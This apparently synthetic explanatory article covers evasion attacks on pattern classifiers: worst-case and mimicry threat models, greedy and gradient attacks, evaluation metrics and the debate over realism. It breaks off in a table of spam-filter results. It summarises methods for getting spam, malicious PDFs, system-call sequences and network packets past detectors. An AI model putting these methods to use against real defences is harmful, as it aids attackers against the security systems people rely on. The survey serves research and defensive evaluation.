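# Worst-case and mimicry attacks on pattern classifiers, and how attack strength is measured

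## Evasion attacks and what a threat model must specify

A pattern classifier is a program that sorts items into classes by their measurable characteristics, usually after learning from labelled examples. Many security products, including spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and fingerprint or face recognition systems, use one to separate a legitimate class from a malicious class, and attackers try to defeat them. An evasion attack is a change to a malicious item, made after the classifier is trained, that causes the classifier to label the item legitimate. For example, a spammer may reword an email so that the filter lets it through.

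How well a classifier withstands evasion depends on the attacker, so a robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In a worst-case attack, the attacker knows the classifier completely and makes the most damaging changes available. In a mimicry attack, the attacker does not know how the classifier scores items, and makes malicious items resemble legitimate ones.

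### A spam filter as a linear classifier

A spam filter first turns each email into a feature vector, a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that describes the email. In the common "bag-of-words" representation, xᵢ is 1 if the i-th word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. The filter then uses a discriminant function g to compute a score g(x), which it compares with a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the filter labels the email malicious when g(x) is 0 or more and legitimate otherwise.

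In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

A word with a positive weight pushes the email towards the malicious class, and a word with a negative weight pushes it towards the legitimate one. The constant w₀, the bias, shifts every score by the same amount. Training chooses the weights from labelled emails.

A hypothetical spam filter gives weights to three words, "pills" (+2), "free" (+1) and "agenda" (−2.5), and has a bias of −1. An email containing "pills" and "free" scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda", the score falls to −0.5 and the email gets through. Misspelling "pills" instead would only lower the score to 0, which still counts as malicious. Researchers call adding such a word good word insertion and misspelling one like "pills" bad word obfuscation.

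The features need not be words. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) treat the open-source filter SpamAssassin as a linear classifier too. It runs several hundred yes-or-no tests on each email, such as one for a malformed header typical of bulk-mailing software, adds up the weights of the tests that come out true, and compares the total with a threshold. Its developers adjust the learned weights by hand because they do not consider them reliable enough against spammers. Neural networks and many support vector machines (SVMs, a family of classifiers common in security work) also compute a g(x), though not as a simple weighted sum.

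Worst-case and mimicry attacks are evasion attacks, in which the adversary changes only the malicious items that reach a trained classifier and leaves its training data and weights alone. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong weights. This is a practical risk for any system that retrains on incoming traffic. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated poisoning against a network intrusion detector. The planted packets had the same byte frequencies as real intrusions. An attacker could build such packets by shuffling an intrusion's bytes, which makes it harmless and so unlikely to raise an alarm during data collection. Under one setting of the detector, performance dropped suddenly as planted packets entered the training set, but under another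 it barely changed until they made up more than 30% of the data.

### Why accuracy on held-out data says little about attack

Designers normally estimate a classifier's performance by training it on part of the collected data and testing it on the rest. This assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the collected data, which stops being true when an adversary reacts to the classifier.

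In 2010, Biggio and colleagues gave two reasons why held-out samples cannot stand in for attacks. First, the malicious samples may contain no evasion attempts. A fingerprint verification data set, for example, typically contains the prints of ordinary impostors but no fake fingers. Second, even when a collection does contain evasion attempts, as spam collections do, they were aimed at the filters in use when the data was collected. A new filter that scores well on such a collection has therefore been tested only against attacks on earlier filters.

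The 2014 paper shows that filters with similar held-out accuracy can differ greatly in how well they withstand an attack. Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails from TREC 2007, a public corpus of about 75,000 real messages, and tested them on the next 10,000. Four were linear SVMs and four used logistic regression, another way of learning linear weights, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. All eight performed very similarly on unaltered email, but they degraded at very different rates under a simulated worst-case attack. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly held up best. Even so, all the spam got through every filter once the attacker could add or obfuscate 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter. The ranking is specific to that corpus and attack, and a different adversary might change it.

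The remedy is to simulate the attack by training the classifier on clean data as usual, then altering the malicious items in the test set as the supposed adversary would, leaving the legitimate items unchanged, and measuring performance again. In the 2014 paper's statistical model, malicious test items come from a mixture of manipulated and unmanipulated samples, and this kind of evasion test sets the manipulated share to 100%. The result therefore depends on how the designer alters the malicious items.

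### The adversary model

Biggio and colleagues describe the adversary by its goal, knowledge and capability, and assume that it acts rationally. The attack strategy is then the best way to reach the goal with the knowledge and capability available.

In describing the adversary's goal, a threat model must specify which property of the system the adversary wants to violate. Evasion violates integrity, since malicious items pass as legitimate. An adversary might also want to block legitimate users (an availability violation) or extract confidential information (a privacy violation). The goal also ranges from targeted, when the adversary cares about one particular item, to indiscriminate, when any malicious item will do. Another choice is how far past the threshold the adversary tries to get. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, originally 2013), Biggio, Corona and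 colleagues point out that an item which only just crosses the threshold is easy to stop, because the defender can move the threshold slightly. They therefore assume an adversary who wants g(x) as low as possible.

The adversary's knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features, the learning method and the form of the decision function, the trained parameters (in a linear filter, the weights and threshold), and any feedback the adversary can get by submitting items and seeing how the classifier labels them. An adversary may have only some of these. The 2014 paper recommends assuming that little of this will stay secret, following the engineering principle that a system should not depend on its attackers' ignorance.

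An evading adversary's capability is limited to changing items submitted after training. The threat model must also state which features the adversary can change and by how much. Some features are hard to change. For example, someone hiding malware in a PDF file cannot feasibly remove content, and adding content may change several features at once. The attack strength is the maximum change allowed per item, written n_max when it is a number of features and d_max when it is a distance.

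The worst-case and mimicry adversaries fit into this scheme as follows.

| | Worst-case adversary | Mimicry adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have malicious items labelled legitimate | The same |
| Knowledge | The features and the trained classifier, including its weights and threshold | The features and some legitimate examples, but not g(x) |
| Capability | Change malicious items after training, up to a set limit | Can be the same |
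| Strategy | Make the permitted change that lowers g(x) most | Make the permitted change that brings the item closest to legitimate ones |

If an experiment gives both adversaries the same limit, the gap between their results measures how much knowing the classifier helps an attacker. Different limits make the gap hard to interpret because it also reflects the difference in their capabilities. At equal limits, the mimicry adversary cannot push g(x) lower than the worst-case adversary can, because both can make the same changes. This holds only if the worst-case adversary finds the minimum, which is easy for a linear classifier with binary features but uncertain for many other classifiers.

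Two of the case studies in the 2014 paper roughly match the two columns. The spam attack assumes perfect knowledge, meaning that the adversary has the features, the weights and the threshold, and seeing the training data would not help further. The other study attacks an identity check that combines a face score with a fingerprint score. The impostor knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system reads, but knows nothing about the decision function and gets no feedback. Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing one of the impostor's two scores with the genuine user's score. They call this spoofing, but it follows the pattern of mimicry, since the attacker copies a legitimate value without knowing how the classifier will use it. At a threshold that normally accepted 0.1% of impostors, a copied face raised the rate to about 10% and a copied fingerprint to about 70%. These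 figures assume a perfect fake, which Biggio and colleagues concede may be too pessimistic. Even so, an attacker's ignorance of g(x) gives little protection if the attacker can copy a feature that strongly affects the decision.

One field study gives some evidence of which kind of adversary is more common. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes this study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. The researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not computed optimal changes. This is a small count from one product, but it suggests that a worst-case test is a better guide to what could happen to a classifier than to what usually happens.

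### Measuring performance under attack

A classifier of this sort produces false positives, which are legitimate items it flags as malicious, and false negatives, which are malicious items it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items but also flags more legitimate ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

One solution is to report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flags a chosen share of legitimate items, say 1%, and then measures the share of malicious items it catches. Evasion does not alter legitimate items, so at that threshold an attack lowers the detection rate and leaves the false positive rate unchanged. Biometrics researchers instead report the share of impostors accepted, so the 70% in the fingerprint case corresponds to a detection rate of 30%.

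The second measure covers a range of thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the curve in one number. For spam filtering most of that curve is irrelevant, because hardly anyone would accept a filter that discards a third of their legitimate mail. The Cagliari papers therefore use a measure that Kolcz and Teo had proposed in 2009, the area for false positive rates up to 10%:

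AUC₁₀% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1

Here TP is the detection rate and FP is the false positive rate. A perfect classifier has a detection rate of 1 across the whole range, so the maximum is 0.1. A classifier that scores items at random gets 0.005. Dividing by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over the range. The logistic regression filter in the 2010 experiments scored 0.0994 without attack, an average detection rate of 99.4%. A value of zero means the filter catches no spam at any threshold within the range.

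The two measures can give conflicting results. A filter that catches nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC₁₀% of 0.09, which looks good, but it would be useless to an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.5%.

### Origins of the vocabulary

The study of evasion grew out of spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi and others modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a two-player game, and found that a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's likely moves could significantly outperform one that was not. In 2006 Barreno and others published a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, which later work extended. The taxonomy introduced the distinction between "causative" attacks, which influence training, and "exploratory" attacks, which only exploit the trained classifier. The kinds of violation in the 2014 adversary model,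 and its scale from targeted to indiscriminate attacks, come from the same line of work.

Much of the terminology for evasion tests comes from a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy, and it changed from paper to paper. In 2010 Biggio and colleagues compared "worst-case", "non-worst-case" and "random" attacks. The worst-case attacker worked through the features in order of their true weights. The other two used a partly or completely scrambled order, so the less informed attacker had a poor estimate of the weights and did not imitate legitimate mail. *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) presents a defence, a method for building classifiers around a model of how attacks change the data.

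"Mimicry" has a narrower sense in the 2013 paper. Biggio and colleagues borrowed the word from network intrusion detection to name an extra term in the attacker's calculation that favours changes towards known legitimate samples. An attacker with perfect knowledge can use that term too. The paper's threat models are "perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge", where the limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of classifier and must estimate the rest. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) uses "worst-case" outside evasion, for an attacker who knows all the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) sorts attacks into poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches.

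The NIST taxonomy of 2025 keeps most of this structure under newer names. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an integrity violation at the deployment stage, in which the attacker controls the testing data, and call the altered item an adversarial example. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has almost no knowledge but may be able to submit queries, and a gray-box attacker falls between the two. They justify white-box tests, despite the strong assumptions, as a way to check a system against "worst-case adversaries".

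The NIST glossary has no entry for mimicry. An imitator who knows the features and has a sample of legitimate items would count as gray-box. So would an attacker who uses similar knowledge to train a surrogate for the target classifier and then computes the most damaging change against the surrogate. These two attackers may change the same email in very different ways, so a gray-box result needs a description of the attack as well as the label.

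## The worst-case adversary: the most damaging change within a limit

The worst-case adversary knows the discriminant function g and starts from a malicious item x. Among all the items close enough to x, it looks for the one with the lowest score:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

Here x′ is the altered item and d measures how far it has moved from x. Biggio and colleagues formulated evasion this way in 2013. For a spam filter with yes/no word features, they use the Hamming distance, which counts the features whose values differ, so the spammer may add or obfuscate at most n_max words. Other kinds of features need other distance measures, and some changes are harder for an attacker to make than others.

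The adversary uses the whole allowance because a small shift of the threshold would stop an item that scores only just below zero. Minimising g also helps the evaluator, because the lowest reachable score does not depend on the threshold. If the filter blocks every email that scores t or more, some permitted change gets an email through exactly when its lowest reachable score is below t. An evaluator who computes that score once for each email can therefore work out the worst-case detection rate at every threshold, and the worst-case AUC₁₀%. An attack that stops just below zero gives the correct worst-case detection rate only for a threshold of zero.

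Much of the later literature instead looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack algorithms, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call attacks of this kind "minimum-norm" attacks, and call attacks that do the most harm within a set limit "fixed-budget" attacks. At one fixed threshold, the two versions give the same information, because an item can evade within a limit exactly when its smallest evading change is within that limit.

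### An exact solution for linear filters

With yes/no features every change is a flip. Inserting word i adds its weight wᵢ to the score, and removing the word subtracts wᵢ. A flip therefore lowers g in two cases: the word is absent and has a negative weight, or it is present and has a positive one. Either way the score falls by |wᵢ|. Call such a flip useful. The algorithm that Biggio and colleagues gave in 2010 is short:

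1. After training, sort the features by absolute weight, largest first.
2. For each spam email, go down the list, making each flip that is useful and leaving the other features alone.
3. Stop after n_max flips, or at the end of the list.

An exchange argument proves that no other permitted set of flips lowers g more. Let S be the set of flips the algorithm makes and T any other permitted set. Flips that are not useful never lower g, so removing them from T does not raise it. T now has no more flips than S, because S holds either n_max useful flips or every useful flip there is. If T contains a flip j that S lacks, S must contain a flip i that T lacks. The algorithm made flip i and stopped before reaching j, so |wᵢ| ≥ |wⱼ|. Replacing j with i in T changes g by |wⱼ| − |wᵢ|, which is at most zero, and keeps the number of flips the same. Repeating this turns T into a subset of S, and adding any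 flips still missing lowers g further. No step raised g, so S lowers g at least as much as the original T.

The proof requires that the effects of the flips add up and that every flip counts equally toward the limit. It still works if some flips are impossible. For a spammer who can add words but not disguise them, we can drop the removals from the list of flips and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. The proof fails if a single action changes several features at once, or if some flips count more than others, since two flips that count less may then do more damage than one that counts more.

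The pseudocode printed in 2010 has an off-by-one error. Its loop counts changes from zero and continues while the count is at most n_MAX, so it can make n_MAX + 1 changes, although the accompanying text allows only "up to" n_MAX. The loop should continue only while the count is less than n_MAX. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues correctly described the procedure as stopping after n_max changes. The error probably did not affect the 2010 experiments, because their results at an attack strength of zero match the results without an attack, and the printed loop would have changed a word even at zero.

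### A worked example

A hypothetical filter has a bias of −1.0 and seven words with these weights: "prize" +2.0, "free" +1.5, "click" +0.5, "regards" −0.3, "meeting" −0.5, "invoice" −1.0 and "thesis" −2.5. A spam email contains "prize", "free" and "click", so it scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 3.0 and the filter blocks it. All seven flips are useful here, because the email contains every word with a positive weight and none with a negative one. The algorithm makes them in this order:

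| Changes allowed (n_max) | Change added at this step | Lowest score g(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.0 |
| 1 | Insert "thesis" | 0.5 |
| 2 | Remove "prize" | −1.5 |
| 3 | Remove "free" | −3.0 |
| 4 | Insert "invoice" | −4.0 |
| 5 | Remove "click" | −4.5 |
| 6 | Insert "meeting" | −5.0 |
| 7 | Insert "regards" | −5.3 |

This email needs two changes to get through, because a single change lowers its score by at most 2.5. The loop printed in 2010 would make both changes even with a limit of one, and would wrongly report that the email evades at strength 1. Each row of the table keeps the changes of the row above, so a single pass down the list gives the lowest score for every value of n_max. The drops get smaller because the algorithm uses the heaviest weights first.

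A spammer who could only insert words would also need two changes, adding "thesis" and "invoice", but the score would fall only to −0.5. If the defender lowered the threshold to −1, the filter would block this version and still pass the one that scores −1.5. If the spam had already contained "thesis", it would have scored 0.5, and the algorithm would have skipped that word and removed "prize" first.

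The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the order of the list. In the 2010 experiments with logistic regression filters and 20,000 words, an attacker who knew the weights needed fewer than 20 changes per email to lower AUC₁₀% to 0.08, an average detection rate of 80%. A less informed attacker, working through a scrambled list, needed more than 60.

### Gradient descent for non-linear classifiers

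In a non-linear classifier the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single ranking of features works for every item. The usual substitute is gradient descent. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how steeply the score rises as each feature increases, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the score fastest. The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues repeats such steps:

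1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from the original item, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop when a step no longer lowers the score by more than a small amount.

The stopping test printed in the paper subtracts the two scores in the wrong order, so an implementation that followed it literally would stop after the first step that lowered g.

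Features that take only whole values, such as word counts, need an adjustment because a gradient step may change them by a fraction. The method in the 2013 paper moves to the permitted neighbour whose change best matches the downhill direction, provided that it lowers the score. This avoids the many classifier evaluations needed to test every neighbour.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w at every point, so the descent keeps the same direction until it meets a constraint. Biggio and colleagues saw this when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their features counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in the file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Against a linear SVM, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized. With the threshold set so that the SVM wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate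 files, it missed almost every malicious file after only 5 to 10 added keywords.

An item altered in this way need not look legitimate. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They allowed the grey levels of the image's 784 pixels to change by 5,000 in total, about 2.5% of the largest change possible. The classifier reliably labelled the altered 3 as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. To cause the error, the attack only had to make the image unlike the 3s the classifier had learned to recognize.

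Gradient descent finds its way by the local slope, so it can stop far from the lowest permitted score. An SVM with the widely used RBF kernel shows one way this happens. Its score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and training sets the αᵢ and b. Each example contributes a hill or a hollow whose width depends on γ. Far from all the examples every exponential is close to zero, so the score flattens out at b and the gradient vanishes. If b is positive, an item that drifts out there is stuck on a plateau that the classifier still labels malicious. The 2013 paper illustrates the problem with a classifier whose boundary closes around the legitimate examples. Some descent paths lead away from the malicious examples into empty space and never enter the legitimate region.

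A neural network's score can also be flat because of the sigmoid function at its output. The networks in the 2013 experiments pass a raw value h(x) through this function to get a score g(x) between 0 and 1, and the gradient of that score contains the factor g(x)(1 − g(x)). For a file that the network scores at 0.999, the factor is about 0.001. Similar factors from the hidden units can shrink the gradient further. Gradient descent on g alone stopped within a few steps for most malicious files, so the networks seemed much more robust than the SVMs. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, the same networks missed far more attacks at the same limits, which showed that they had seemed robust only because the first search failed.

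An attacker with full knowledge can remove some of the flatness by descending h instead of g. The sigmoid always rises with h, so the same item minimises both. The flat spots inside the network and the local minima remain. A local minimum is a point where every small step raises the score, even though a lower score exists elsewhere.

### Exact search over discrete changes

Searching the permitted changes systematically can avoid local minima, but there are usually too many to check one by one. With 20,000 yes/no features, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to flip exactly five.

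*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) showed how to skip most of that work in some cases. It treats the possible feature vectors as points in a network, joined by links that stand for single modifications. The length of each link measures the size of the modification. The attack is then a search for the shortest route from the original item to any item the classifier labels differently. The search uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, which ranks each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first evading item that A* selects is provably the closest. For a linear classifier, the straight-line distance to the decision boundary is never too high, because the possible items are a subset of the points in the space and no route through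 them can be shorter than the straight line.

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression model that distinguished automated Twitter accounts from human ones. Its features included how many tweets, replies and likes an account had, sorted into ranges, and each modification moved one feature to the next range up or down. A* explored about as many items as a plain search in order of cost when evasion took only a few modifications, but it was increasingly faster when evasion took more. The researchers also multiplied the estimate by a constant, which speeds up the search but weakens the guarantee. With a constant of 5, the search was about a hundred times faster, and every answer was still optimal, although the guarantee allows up to five times the minimum cost. With a constant of 1,000, the worst answer had only 1.5 times the minimum cost.

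This attack minimises cost and stops as soon as the label changes, so it does not find the lowest score. Kulynych and colleagues also call their adversary's strategy "mimicry", meaning that it starts from a known example and transforms it step by step, although the adversary knows every parameter of the model. The method depends on a good lower estimate of the remaining cost, which is easy to compute for linear models but much harder for deep networks. Of the earlier attacks they reviewed on text classifiers, malware detectors and app recommendations, seven used greedy or similar searches that offered no guarantee.

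### Few-feature attacks on neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks call an attack that limits the number of changed features an L0 attack. The limit is the same as n_max, but the problem is much harder for a neural network than for a linear filter. Finding the smallest set of changes that evades detection is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The count also has no useful gradient to guide the search, because each feature's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature changes at all.

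Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation in which a change δᵢ to feature i contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the count, and a change of 0.01 adds about 0.09. Gradient descent can then pursue evasion and reduce the number of changes at the same time. On its own, it would make many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets every change below a cut-off to zero. The attack raises the cut-off while the item evades and lowers it when the item does not.

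Across 18 image classifiers, σ-zero generally needed fewer changes than other attacks. Against one network trained to resist attack, it changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, compared with 52 for the best of the similarly fast attacks. In the same experiments, an older method, the Brendel and Bethge attack, succeeded on only 14.7% of images against another such network, even when it could change every value. It succeeded on all of them when given a starting image that the network already misclassified. An evaluator who ran only the first version would have concluded that the network withstood unlimited changes on 85% of images.

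Such failures are common enough that the attacks need testing. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They compared every attack with a composite that takes, for each image, the smallest successful change found by any of them. A score of 100% means an attack matched the composite throughout. On the small photographs, σ-zero scored 98.4% and the next L0 attack 85.3%. The choice of implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. One attack that limits the total size of the changes scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a popular library, because the library's default of five random starts instead of one used up the allowed passes.

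No single attack reached 100%, so Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several. Even the composite is only the best result found so far, so the true minimum may be smaller. The benchmark also omits malware and other security data, where features depend on one another in ways that pixels do not.

It is not clear which L0 attack is strongest. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduces Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two gradient-based attacks and one random search for 10,000 steps each. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls this combination the most powerful sparse attack. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero won 17 of 18 comparisons, but their experiments ran Sparse-AutoAttack's three components separately and for far fewer steps, so they don't show how σ-zero would do against the full combination. Newer methods are still not guaranteed to find the true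 optimum. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves that its algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, but this may be only a local minimum.

### When a worst-case result bounds the damage

Designers run worst-case tests because they hope for a guarantee that covers attackers they have not seen. Let m(x) be the lowest score g that any permitted change to x can produce. An adversary limited to those changes, whatever it knows, can only produce an x′ with g(x′) ≥ m(x). If m(x) is at or above the threshold, no such adversary can get x past the classifier. The share of malicious items that meet this condition is therefore a lower bound on the detection rate.

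This reasoning requires the true minimum. An incomplete search returns a score at or above m(x). If that score is below the threshold, the search has found a working attack. Otherwise, the item may still be vulnerable, since a better search might succeed. The detection rate measured with gradient descent is therefore at least as high as the true worst-case rate, which makes it an upper bound when the designer wanted a lower one. The 2010 algorithm avoids this problem for linear filters, and A* does so where its estimate holds. For other models, it would also be enough to prove that no permitted change can push g below a certain value, and formal methods can supply such a proof for some classifiers.

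The guarantee also covers only the changes that the evaluator allowed. A bound computed over added and misspelled words does not apply to a spammer who puts the whole message into an image. Allowing too many changes is safer but makes the bound loose. An evaluator who lets the attacker delete keywords from a PDF file will count some attacks as successful even though they would have broken the file, and may reject a detector that no real attacker could beat.

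The result also depends on the limit. The filter in the worked example withstands any single change but fails against two, so a certificate for n_max = 1 is correct but nearly worthless. A limit on the total change may also be too crude. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies attacks limited by the sum of the changes to all features, which allows either a few large changes or many small ones. It varied how concentrated the changes could be and found differences in the attacks' success that a single test at the same total had hidden. If a real attacker can make only small edits to any one feature, the test should include that restriction.

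### The dispute over realism

Critics of worst-case testing say that the adversary it assumes hardly exists. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against sophisticated attacks low priority. Its evidence includes the study of a phishing detector in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they added that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by computed attacks of this kind.

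They also object that the classifier is only one part of what an attacker must beat. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. It also responds with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change made the difference. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. The first-place team used 320 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should include the resources an attacker needs, including human effort, and that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value.

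Other papers have extended this criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented "real-world" attacks and finds, among other problems, that academics carried out some of them without malice and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, that these systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries, and that their features constrain one another. It regards changes made without any knowledge of the model as the practical threat.

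The evidence that such attacks are rare is weaker than it looks. The phishing study examined pages about which the detector was uncertain, meaning those that scored close to the threshold. An adversary who minimises g moves a page as far past the threshold as the limit allows, so a successful worst-case attack would tend to be missing from that sample. It might also be missing from an incident database, since the victim may see only an ordinary missed detection. Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

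The form of an attack also does not reveal what the attacker knew. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026), a study of what defenders can infer from observed attacks, proves this for linear models. It describes an attacker by its knowledge, capability and objective, and shows that for any observed attack and any fixed choice of two of these, some value of the third makes the attack optimal. A spammer who inserts "thesis" may have read the filter's weights or made a lucky guess.

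Defenders of worst-case testing reply that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Biggio and colleagues call their approach "security by design", and argue that fixing weaknesses before deployment means real attackers need more time and skill to find new ones. Some filters' details are already public. The SpamAssassin project publishes its tests and their default weights, so a spammer facing a filter with standard settings can download most of what the worst-case adversary is assumed to know. A linear filter's ranking of words by weight is also the same for every email, so one person who obtains it can pass it on to any number of spammers who don't know how to compute it.

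*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random small changes, keep the best one and repeat. This takes more attempts than following the gradient and requires some feedback from the classifier or a copy of it. An attacker with a small training sample and the classifier's labels can also build a surrogate classifier. In the 2013 PDF experiments, attacks computed on surrogates worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge.

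The critics have a stronger case when the question is how to allocate resources for defence. A worst-case bound is valid even if no attacker ever reaches it, but a designer who gives up accuracy on ordinary spam to improve that bound accepts a definite loss to guard against an attack that may never happen. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the likely attackers can do, and many of them can do little more than imitate legitimate items.

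## The mimicry adversary: imitating legitimate examples

The mimicry adversary knows the features and has some legitimate examples to copy, but it does not know g. It guesses that a classifier that passes legitimate items will probably also pass an item that resembles them. The attacker can prepare the item in private and submit only the finished version, so there are no probing attempts for the defender to notice.

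### Origins in intrusion detection

The name "mimicry" comes from research on intrusion detection, where many detectors learn only what normal behaviour looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied a detector called pH, which monitors a program's system calls. These are the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. In essence, pH records every run of six consecutive calls that the program makes during normal use, and later treats any unrecorded run of six as a sign of intrusion.

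An attacker who has taken control of the program wants it to make a harmful sequence of calls. Wagner and Soto padded the sequence with calls that have no effect, such as opening a file that does not exist, until every run of six calls matched one on record. Nearly any call can serve as padding, because the attacker can make it fail by passing it invalid arguments, and the detectors of the time ignored whether calls succeeded. A mimicry attack exists exactly when some sequence does the intended harm and is accepted by the detector. Wagner and Soto described the set of harmful sequences and the set of accepted ones as finite-state machines, which allowed a program to search for a sequence in both sets in under a second.

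Wagner and Soto tried the method on a published attack against a file-transfer server. The first search found nothing, because the attack used three calls that no acceptable sequence could include. They then changed the aim from opening a command shell to adding an account with full privileges to the password file, which takes eight calls. The search found a sequence of more than 130 calls that included these eight and would raise no alarm. They checked the sequence against the record of normal behaviour but did not run it as a live attack, and they tested only one attack, one server program and one detector.

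The attacker knows how the detector works and can approximate its record of normal behaviour by examining similar machines. A detector of this kind derives its decision rule from legitimate examples alone, so an attacker who imitates them knows nearly everything about it and is almost a worst-case adversary. The gap between mimicry and the worst case is larger when the classifier also learns from malicious examples, because its weights then depend on both classes.

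*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied mimicry to network traffic. It targeted PAYL, which records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and flags packets that deviate too far. The attacker watches normal traffic and builds a similar profile. A substitution table then replaces the most common bytes of the attack code with the most common bytes of normal traffic, and padding adjusts the remaining frequencies to match the profile. A short routine in the packet reverses the substitution on arrival.

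Padding can dilute a byte that is too common, but it cannot remove it. If f(x) is the share of byte x in normal traffic and f̂(x) is its share in the disguised code, an exact match requires the code to grow by a factor of at least

δ = max f̂(x) / f(x), over all bytes x

If a byte makes up 6% of the disguised code but only 3% of normal traffic, the attacker would have to at least double the code's length with padding to match the normal frequency. Fogla and colleagues could reduce the padding needed per packet by spreading the code over several packets.

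They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department and gave the attacker traffic from the following day. The attacker's profile settled after only 8 to 40 packets, depending on packet length and on whether the profile counted single bytes or pairs. When PAYL flagged 0.1% of normal packets, the attack evaded it with a single packet of 1,460 bytes. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attacker still needed only two or three such packets. Profiling byte pairs hardly helped the defender. Pairs are harder to match, but they also vary more in normal traffic, so PAYL needed a much looser threshold to avoid false alarms.

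### Good words in spam

Spammers had meanwhile begun to pad their messages with innocent words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how well this works when the spammer gets no feedback. They trained two filters on about half a million emails that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a logistic regression filter and the other used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as independent evidence. They set both to a false positive rate of 10% and estimated how many added words would get the median blocked spam through:

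| Words the spammer adds | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| The most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
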